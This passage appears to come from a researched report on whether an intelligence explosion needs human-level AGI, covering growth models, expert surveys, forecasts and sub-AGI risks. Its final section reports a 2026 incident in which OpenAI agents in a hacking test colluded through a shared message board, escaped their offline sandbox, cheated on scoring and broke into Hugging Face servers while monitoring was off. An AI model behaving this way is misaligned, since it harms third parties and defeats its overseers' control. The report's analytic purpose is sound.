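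The tasks are complements, which means that a surplus of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. Ten times as much code is of limited use if nobody has time to decide what to test. Suppose that a company has *L* human researchers, divides the work as well as possible, and has enough AI labour to leave people free for the tasks that only they can do. Its research capacity is then

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

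The first term comes from AI and the second from people. The elasticity σ (sigma) measures how easily one task can replace another. At 0, no task can replace another, and at 1 or above, the tasks are no longer complements. Tadepalli uses 0.61. Putting this into the formula gives the following research capacities, as multiples of what the human researchers could do alone.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | AI labour 1,000 times the human workforce | AI labour 10,000 times the human workforce | Unlimited AI labour |
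|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 207 | 315 | 366 |
| 99% | 959 | about 7,800 | about 134,000 |

If AI can do 90% of research tasks, ten times as much AI labour raises research capacity by only about half, because people still have to do the other 10%, which limits the pace. If AI labour is instead fixed at 1,000 times the human workforce, making AI more capable helps a lot at first. But research capacity can never exceed 1,001 times what people could do alone, because automating more tasks spreads the same computers over more work without adding to the total supply of labour.

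An explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve quickly. By "explosion" Tadepalli means an acceleration that sustains itself with no new computers and no new human researchers. As AI technology improves, AI labour grows and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. He measures the first by an exponent η (eta) and the second by an exponent μ (mu). With λ again standing for crowding among researchers and β for ideas getting harder to find, an explosion happens if and only if both of these returns are above 1:

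- efficiency returns = λη / β
- capability returns = λμ / ((1−σ)β)

The lower of efficiency returns and capability returns sets the long-run pace. Efficiency returns are the *r* of the earlier models, applied to the cost of running AI rather than training it. Capability returns, the new condition, measure how quickly automation raises the limit that human-only tasks place on research.

In this model, the share of research tasks that require humans can fall from 10% to 1% to 0.1% but never reaches zero, and each tenfold fall raises the limit 366-fold. People keep moving to the tasks AI still cannot do, so they can remain necessary throughout an intelligence explosion.

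### What the estimates show

Tadepalli estimates how much research improves AI's efficiency by comparing two growth rates. The output that AI produces from a given amount of computing power has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of these rates on a logarithmic scale is 1.07, which means that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. That is barely more than the doubling needed to maintain the pace of improvement.

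He measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes in half its attempts. Task length is how long a skilled person takes. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He also estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. These figures give capability returns of 3.45.

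| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain number from a range that reflects the published evidence. An explosion happened in 49% of them. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the ranges are partly a matter of choice and the data are poor. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. Slow capability growth was the only obstacle in 7%.

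Someone who expects a permanent gap in AI's abilities has reason to doubt that 7%, because the model assumes that the human-only share keeps shrinking at a steady rate relative to AI progress, which this person denies. The evidence for the assumption is also thin. To estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks, Tadepalli used the 15 tasks in METR's collection that took people more than four hours, none of which took more than 18.5 hours. METR's tasks also have a clear scope, and a computer can score them, so choosing a laboratory's research agenda seems unlikely to be just a longer version of them.

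The efficiency estimate is also uncertain. Its four sources give annual growth rates from 9% to about 220%, and Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. His model also omits the need for computing power to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion even if both returns were above 1. But it may understate how fast progress could be, because it accounts for AI becoming far better than any human at choosing research directions only as a gain in efficiency.

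### If some research always needs people

Suppose instead that the human-only share of AI research stops shrinking. Tadepalli does not work out this case, but it follows from his equations:

1. Fix α at some value below 1, such as 0.9, and let AI labour *X* grow without limit.
2. Because σ is below 1, the exponent on *X* is negative, so the AI term in the formula for *R* shrinks towards zero.
3. Only the human term is left, and research capacity approaches a ceiling of L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)).
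4. With σ at 0.61, the exponent is about −2.56. The ceiling is then about 366 times the human workforce if AI can do 90% of the tasks, and about 134,000 times if it can do 99%.
5. Research effort can no longer grow, but ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows down.

The ceiling of 366 times the human workforce is the product of two factors. The first is 10, because once AI does 90% of the tasks, all the researchers can work on the other 10%, which gives each of those tasks ten times as many people. The second is about 37, because abundant output from the automated tasks can partly make up for the slower human work. If it could not compensate at all, σ would be 0 and the ceiling would be only 10 times the human workforce, as in the example that Thorstad's bottleneck argument relies on. If σ were 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range, the ceiling would be about 760,000 times. No one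 has measured σ for AI research, and the 0.61 used here comes from a model of automation in the wider economy, so 366 is only an illustration.

A permanent gap inside AI research would therefore allow a burst of progress, possibly a very large one, but no sustained explosion. A company with millions of AI researchers and thousands of human ones would be roughly in the first column of the table, where AI that can do 90% of the tasks gives 207 times the original research capacity. Even with severe crowding (λ = 0.4), research would go about 8 times as fast, and five years of human-paced progress would take about seven months. This counts as an intelligence explosion under the definition based on pace, but not under Tadepalli's stricter definition, because it cannot sustain itself. If β were 0.6, each doubling of software quality would take about 1.5 times as long as the one before.

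In its report, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may never acquire good research taste but argues that the evidence "still implies compounding acceleration". People would spend most of their time setting directions, which Anthropic estimates is a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude would do the rest. If that share were 5% and never fell, research capacity could rise to about 2,200 times that of the human workforce, but the acceleration would stop compounding as capacity approached that ceiling. On a smaller scale, human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic because AI now writes so much code there.

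If the permanent gap lies outside AI research, there is no such ceiling. In the model, α depends only on research tasks, so a lasting inability to comfort a grieving patient or teach a class of six-year-olds would not affect it. AI that could never do these important cognitive tasks would never reach human-level AGI, but an intelligence explosion could still happen if efficiency improved fast enough and experiments did not need too much computing power.

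The boundary between the two cases is not entirely clear. Human research teams also need people who can settle arguments, hire well and notice when a colleague is exhausted. An automated laboratory could do without much of this work, which exists only because the researchers are human, but it would still need to decide which problems are worth solving. Since AI's clearest weaknesses in 2026 include this kind of judgement, anyone who expects today's weaknesses to be permanent should probably expect a burst. A self-sustaining explosion is more plausible if AI permanently lacks something like social skill instead.

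### A collection of narrow systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described how AI could improve rapidly without any single machine that improves itself. Companies would automate AI development one piece at a time, with some systems proposing designs, others training models and others testing them. Each system would provide a limited service, as a translation program does. Together the systems would develop new services faster and faster, until the services covered almost everything people wanted done.

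Drexler's proposal is mainly an alternative to the picture of AGI as one agent with its own long-term goals. It is not an alternative to human-level AGI as this report defines it, which includes a set of systems working together. If the services jointly reached human level, together they would be an AGI, even though no single service was. Drexler's subtitle, *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, also suggests that the services together could count as general intelligence.

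A collection might instead have no service for some task but be able to build one in two weeks. People also need time to learn new tasks, so this delay should not disqualify the collection from counting as human-level, as long as it builds the service itself. If human engineers have to step in every time, they are supplying part of the general ability and the collection has not reached human level. Drexler's route could therefore lead to an intelligence explosion without human-level AGI, but only while the collection is incomplete in some important way. Such a collection might still be safer than one powerful agent, because no single system would need a plan for the whole world.

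### Enhanced people and networks

Vinge's 1993 essay describes routes to superhuman intelligence that do not require a machine with human-level abilities. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. People might connect to computers so closely that the combination counts as superhuman. Or a large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building it from nothing.

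Any of these routes could produce minds far more intelligent than today's best humans without human-level AGI, because the intelligence would not belong to an artificial system alone. This would be a singularity in Vinge's sense but not an intelligence explosion in the endpoint sense, so it does not contradict the rule that such an explosion entails AGI.

Biological enhancement is unlikely to be fast. If parents selected embryos for intelligence, the children would need at least twenty years to grow up and start improving the technique, so three rounds would take about sixty years. Devices that connect brains to computers could improve more quickly, although surgery and clinical trials would slow them down. Chan and colleagues speculate that AI might speed up the development of these devices and let people think and coordinate much faster.

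This could also raise the ceiling in Tadepalli's model, because the ceiling is proportional to *L*. If better tools made people ten times as productive at the tasks AI cannot do, the ceiling would be ten times higher. If their productivity kept rising as AI improved, a sustained explosion could still be possible even if AI could never do some of the tasks in AI research.

Superhuman networks arguably already exist without having caused an intelligence explosion. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who pointed out in 2010 that groups of people working with computers already do things no individual could. Intel, for instance, used its latest chips to design better chips, a direct feedback loop. Yet the growth of Intel and most other large technology companies slowed as they got bigger. Vinding adds that if software engineers suddenly became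 a million times more numerous, shortages of hardware and energy would soon hold them back.

Naam's example is a good reason not to assume that every feedback loop leads to runaway growth. But it mostly concerns loops in which people still did much of the work, and Intel could not copy its engineers the way software can be copied. A company's revenue growth is also a poor measure of how fast its technology improves. Vinding's point about hardware is stronger, but hardware may not become the main constraint until software has improved a great deal.

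### Would human-level AGI soon follow?

The main objection is that this combination would not last. If AI could do almost all AI research, it could also work on whatever AI was still bad at. A company with the equivalent of millions of researchers would assign some of them to fix its systems' remaining weaknesses, because doing so would be worth a lot of money. Anthropic also expects systems that can automate AI research to have skills that transfer to the rest of science. On this view, an explosion without AGI is just the period between the automation of AI research and the arrival of AGI, which is why some forecasters give separate dates for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and for AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks (TED-AI).

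The objection is strong. At 8 times the human pace, twenty years of work on the last gaps would take two and a half years. An intelligence explosion would be under way without AGI during that time, but only as a brief stage before AGI arrived.

This argument has two gaps, however. Skill at AI research may not transfer to fields such as biology, where feedback is slower and more expensive. An explosion also has to end, since, as Chan and colleagues point out, *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits. If AI still lacked some ability at that point, researchers would already have used up the easy improvements, and AI could go on lacking that ability for a very long time.

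Whether "very long" could become "never" depends on which of the four grounds for "never" is correct.

*Impossible in principle.* The objection does not defeat this ground, because faster research cannot find a method that does not exist. If Penrose is right about ordinary digital computers, even a million automated researchers could not produce human-level AGI on them, although they might help people build some other kind of machine.

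Catastrophe also remains a possible reason for never reaching human-level AGI, since an intelligence explosion might itself cause the disaster, and defences might not keep up. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

*A choice not to build human-level AGI.* A ban on highly general systems could lead to an intelligence explosion without human-level AGI if it let companies keep automating AI research with narrower systems. Something similar happened on a small scale in August 2026, when OpenAI put extra security restrictions on its Astra model. Over the following week, computing power for experiments with that class of model fell by 59%, but increased use of other models made up for about 85% of the drop.

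Such a ban would be hard to maintain. If an intelligence explosion made training a thousand times more efficient, a project that once needed 100,000 chips would need 100, and many more groups could afford enough chips to break the ban. Anthropic already considers training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos.

An intelligence explosion would weaken the argument that human-level AGI is *impracticable* more than the other arguments that it will never be reached, because it would greatly increase the amount of research that anyone could do. An estimate that AGI needs centuries of work at today's pace would no longer be a reason to think it will never arrive.

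Research may not be able to relieve every shortage. Some abilities may depend on feedback that takes decades to arrive, such as how a childhood treatment affects people in old age. That would delay human-level AGI rather than prevent it, because the feedback would eventually arrive. A mathematical barrier would be a stronger reason to expect that human-level AGI is never reached. If the work needed to learn some human ability doubled with every extra detail in a situation, even the ten-trillion-fold gain in effective compute that Forethought considers possible would cover only about 43 more details. No one has shown that any important human ability is this hard to learn, and the best-known attempt, by van Rooij and colleagues, does not succeed.

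## How surveys and forecasters relate the two

Forecasters usually estimate human-level AGI and an intelligence explosion separately, but they disagree about which comes first. In the main surveys up to 2023, AI researchers estimated when machines would match humans and what would happen afterwards. The most discussed forecasts of late 2026 predict that AI will take over AI research first and that general ability will result later. Hardly anyone has published a probability for an explosion without AGI.

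### What AI researchers expected before 2024

In 2012 and 2013, researchers sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts. The median respondent gave "high-level machine intelligence" an even chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence, a pace that would not require an intelligence explosion.

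Respondents could also answer "never". About one in six said the chance would never reach 90%, and about one in 25 said it would never reach 50%. Saying it would never reach 90% implies only a chance of more than 10% that such machines never arrive. So a sizeable minority of these experts took that possibility seriously, but very few thought it the likelier outcome.

A later series of surveys included direct questions about an intelligence explosion. For the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the research group AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 replied. They read an argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct, 46% chose a range below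 41%, 21% chose "about even", and 33% chose a range above 60%.

The argument assumes that AI does nearly all research, which a system might manage without reaching human level at everything else. A respondent could accept the argument without expecting an explosion, because they might think AI will never do nearly all research. The other two questions about an explosion assumed that high-level machine intelligence exists. The median answers were as follows.

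| After high-level machine intelligence arrives | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technology improves dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten | 20% | 80% |
| Machines are vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

The typical respondent therefore considered a great acceleration more likely than superintelligence, which fits the distinction between the process and endpoint senses. But the 60% may overstate how many expected superintelligence, because AI Impacts counted machines as "vastly better" if they were vastly cheaper. A machine that equalled a good lawyer at a thousandth of the price would have qualified.

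In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated these questions in October 2023 with a much larger group of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. The medians did not change. Grace and colleagues concluded that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but thought it had a substantial chance of happening.

### Sixty-nine years between two similar questions

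The same survey shows how much a forecast of AGI depends on wording. Some participants estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The combined answers gave an even chance of machines reaching this level for tasks by 2047 and for occupations by 2116.

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecasts for when machines could do every task and when they could do every occupation were more than sixty years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why, because a job consists of tasks, and a machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job too. One possible reason is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Another is that people asked about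 occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have reminded them how much a job involves.

The survey's wording covers physical work for both milestones, so the gap between them should not reflect an expectation that thinking machines will arrive long before capable robots, although some participants may have read "task" as "mental task". Both milestones are therefore stricter than human-level AGI, which concerns only cognitive tasks and has no condition about price. A system that diagnosed patients as well as doctors do, but at twice the cost, would count towards human-level AGI but not towards either milestone. The 2047 date is therefore not quite a forecast of human-level AGI, which could come sooner.

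Forecasts for the same milestone also depended on how the question was asked. Half the participants named a year for a given probability, and their answers implied a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 17 years. The other half gave a probability for a given year, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Two researchers with the same beliefs might therefore report 2040 and 2057, depending on which question they were asked.

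The combined forecast also put some events in an impossible order. It dated the full automation of AI research jobs and the solution of a long-standing open problem in mathematics later than the point at which machines could do every task, even though AI research and mathematics are made of tasks. Grace and colleagues gave each question to only some of the participants, so the combined forecast could be inconsistent even if no participant contradicted themselves.

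When participants in 2023 named an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, they most often suggested computing and mathematical jobs. Many AI researchers therefore expected work like their own to be among the last automated. Anyone who expects an intelligence explosion before AGI has to believe that machines will be able to do AI research relatively early.

### What researchers said in interviews

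For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. The interviews covered whether AI would automate AI research, what might hold that automation back, whether companies would release such systems, and what governments should do.

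The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI building more advanced AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. This definition does not include human-level ability, so the interviewees could discuss an explosion without assuming AGI. Seventeen interviewees described a gradual path in which AI gets very good at programming, then takes over more and more of the research. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

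Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, and eleven mentioned limited computing power. Fifteen interviewees distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Most of these researchers accepted the feedback loop but disagreed about its strength.

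The sharpest split was between company researchers, who mostly saw a clear path to automated research, and academics, who more often saw major obstacles. To explain the difference, one PhD student said that raising the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", while sceptics said that companies have to impress their investors. Both pressures are probably real, but company researchers also had better evidence, because they could watch systems that nobody outside had seen.

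We can infer little about the field from the proportions themselves. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part, and found ten of their 25 interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR later reported at Anthropic.

### METR's estimate

METR thinks that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It based this judgement partly on its finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the judgement at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

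METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that this is partly because a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started it but would not explain why it lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the rest of the reasoning, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details might give others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

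METR acknowledges other weaknesses, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace were 1.3 times its pace in those months, today's doubling would be a speed-up of only about 1.5 times. Staff claimed to be 12 times as productive, but METR considers this very weak evidence because people answered informal polls with little effort. METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in its conclusion that none will limit progress within a year.

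The estimate also depends on systems that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from one jump. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. He may well be right, but outsiders cannot check METR's figures, which cover a single company.

### Research first, everything else second

Five days after METR published its report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts to earlier dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives dates for two milestones. The narrow one, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), is reached when a company would rather keep its AI and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The general one, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI),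 is an AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

All the authors think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 between 35% and 65%. The SAR forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by a substantial amount.

METR's report was the largest influence on the change. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.6 at the top. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had estimated a less than 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November.

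They then estimated the arrival of a SAR in several ways, including these:

| What the method extends | Estimated arrival of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra research speed that comes with each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
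| Employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, keeping only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of that data. If Anthropic's progress is unusual or METR has misjudged it, several of these dates are wrong for the same reason. The last method keeps only the few simulations that happened to be right about November 2026, and they may have been right for the wrong reasons. On the other hand, most of the simpler methods leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the work, which could make their dates too late.

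Participants in the older surveys assumed machines that could do everything and then considered an explosion. Lifland and colleagues reverse that order, expecting the explosion to begin around the time of a SAR and to produce TED-AI. A SAR might be very bad at running a school or a courtroom. The forecast has no separate date for human-level AGI. It cannot come after TED-AI, but it could come after a SAR, if AI gets very good at research first, or before one, since matching ordinary researchers is easier than replacing the best team in the world.

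A forecaster who separates the milestones this way can estimate the chance that AI will be between them on a given date. Suppose a forecaster gives a SAR a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and TED-AI a 35% chance. If TED-AI always includes the abilities of a SAR, this implies a 25% chance that, at the end of 2027, AI will have taken over AI research but still have serious gaps elsewhere. News coverage tends to omit this distinction. The Indian Express, for example, described recursive self-improvement as a key indicator of AGI.

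Mowshowitz disagrees slightly with the forecast. In a later post, he puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. He agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but he worries that some people are overreacting and thinks much of the change should have come months ago.

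Naam disagrees more deeply in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work inside OpenAI and Google than it does on benchmarks. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's benchmark implied. This is a good reason to distrust dates based on benchmarks alone, but it does not refute METR's estimate, because Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has released less. Naam and METR could both be right if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast on tidy problems and much more slowly on messy ones. In that case, a SAR would probably take longer than the AI Futures Project expects, and TED-AI longer still.

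### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared the previous 18 months of forecasts with what happened in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, made the largest errors. AI experts came closer but also expected too little, while the heads of AI companies expected slightly too much. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but the score reached 94% in September.

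Other forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress. The 2023 survey predicted that a long-standing open problem in mathematics would be solved after 2047, but it was solved in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. By November the group thought the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of that scenario. Lifland's median date for a SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027.

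Todd's results are not enough to conclude that every forecast should move earlier. He scored predictions that can be checked within a year or two, such as test results and company revenue. Nobody can yet score a forecast of human-level AGI in 2047 or of an intelligence explosion in 2027. Long-range predictions of thinking machines have erred in the opposite direction, since Good and Minsky both expected them far too soon. A forecast that moves by three years in three months may also move back just as quickly.

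### Questions that forecasters rarely answer

Most published forecasts leave out some of the reasons why AGI might never arrive. In the 2023 survey, people who estimated when machines could do every task assumed that science would continue without a major disruption, such as a nuclear war or a devastating pandemic. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. These assumptions are sensible for forecasting the technology, but the results don't give the overall chance that it will arrive by a given date. For example, if a SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%.

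The surveys and updates described here also leave out the questions that would show most clearly how a forecaster connects AGI with an explosion:

- If no system reaches human-level AGI by 2100, how likely is it that AI will at some point have made five years of progress within a few months?
- If a SAR exists by the end of 2027, how likely is it that AI will still lack some important cognitive ability in 2037?
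- If AI progress never speeds up sharply, how likely is human-level AGI by 2100?
- If human-level AGI has not arrived by 2100, how likely is each possible reason: impossibility, impracticability, a choice not to build it, or a catastrophe?

Anyone who answers zero to the first question thinks an intelligence explosion requires AGI. The second question tests the common assumption that automated research would soon fill every remaining gap. It is also the only one of the four likely to be settled fairly soon.

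The same people would have to answer all four questions. AI Impacts found in 2022 that the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, while the median for the same outcome through a failure to control AI was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. But different people answered the two questions, so it is impossible to tell whether anyone held both views.

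## Sudden catastrophes that need neither AGI nor an explosion

If nobody ever builds human-level AGI, and AI never compresses years of progress into months, two of the most feared dangers would disappear. No superintelligence would exist to take over the world, and AI's abilities would never advance so far within a few months that governments and companies had no time to respond.

Even if AI never reaches human-level AGI, it might improve for decades, and if it stopped improving tomorrow, people would still have the systems of December 2026. Some disasters require only one or two strong abilities. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* points out that a toddler with a gun can still be deadly. The remaining danger depends on which abilities each kind of disaster requires, whether sub-AGI systems have them, and how many people could die.

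### Biological weapons

Few people want to kill on a large scale, and very few of those know how to make a biological weapon. AI would raise the risk if it gave the rest of them that skill. Some violent groups already use AI for other purposes. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a University of Cambridge finding that Boko Haram militants used several chatbots for combat operations and to design explosive devices.

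The most important ability here is giving expert advice on laboratory work, and AI has it, at least on tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

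However, novices do not get everything they could from a model. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a virology troubleshooting test, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own.

Work in a real laboratory is harder still. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks relevant to producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with their safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. However, the AI group got further at almost every intermediate step, and a pooled analysis estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times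 as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trial is therefore evidence against a very large benefit, but not against a moderate one.

Whether stronger models would change this result depends on why the novices failed. Better advice might not help much if they lacked manual skill. But *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, from Homeland Security News Wire, reports that the non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND analysed the participants' chats and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Better models can fix that problem. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about what today's much stronger ones could do.

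Specialised AI models that learn directly from DNA and can design new genomes may be a greater concern than chatbots, according to a *New York Times* analysis reported by enikos.gr. The Stanford biologist Drew Endy considers chatbots' effect on today's risk relatively limited, according to the same report. The specialised models are far from human-level AGI, since most of them could not do an ordinary task such as writing a letter. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have used one to design a virus, although it infects only bacteria. They also cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards.

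A contagious pathogen could do enormous harm because it keeps spreading after the attack. The Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 13 people when it released nerve gas on Tokyo trains in 1995. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI could add an average of 12,000 deaths a year by raising the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The estimate assumes that AI helps many more science graduates make a dangerous virus and plan an attack.

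If AGI never arrives, small annual risks add up over time. At 0.15% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in fifty years is about 7%. At 1.0% a year, it is about 39%.

Other experts gave similar figures. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities. The latest models already have one of these abilities, matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. But forecasters have overestimated AI's practical effect before. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* reports that the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group in the laboratory trial to finish, when only 5% did.

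### Cyberattacks

To attack computers on a large scale, an AI system has to find and exploit software flaws, which sub-AGI systems can clearly do. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and say that criminals and government-linked groups already use AI in their operations. Up to the end of 2025, however, AI had mostly made familiar attacks faster and more numerous rather than creating new kinds.

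A cyberattack would probably kill fewer people than a pandemic. Malicious code can spread around the world in hours, but it cannot infect people, and engineers can disconnect and repair the machines it damages. Most of the harm would be financial, but the worst cases would involve systems that keep people alive. If an attack cut off electricity and water to a large region for weeks in winter, for example, thousands of people might die, and far more might die if the damage was too widespread for other regions to help.

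### The Hugging Face incident

An AI system can attack someone without anyone misusing it. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although no human had told them to.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the attack began during a test of how well several models could hack. The test used 898 exercises, 198 of which none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and offline, but some that got stuck found a way to leave messages for other agents on a shared internal system, and then a way onto the internet. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used this message board to help one another cheat, about 700 of which joined the attack. They ran commands on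 dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

The apparent motive was a better test score. In their written reasoning, the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could trick it. Most had already got the right answer by cheating, but expected the software to reject it unless they had solved the exercise in the intended way. OpenAI's version did not check how they had solved it, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

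Some agents refused to take part, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical". Another noted that it had no permission to attack a real company, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed messages between agents, as well as forbidden internet access, but the people in charge of a related security problem on July 5 did not understand the significance of these signs. OpenAI was also not running its software for monitoring agents' reasoning on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach. Instead, OpenAI began to investigate on July 19, the day agents gained full control of one of its own research clusters.

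OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused some training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). It also quarantined the model mainly responsible and made monitoring compulsory for its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

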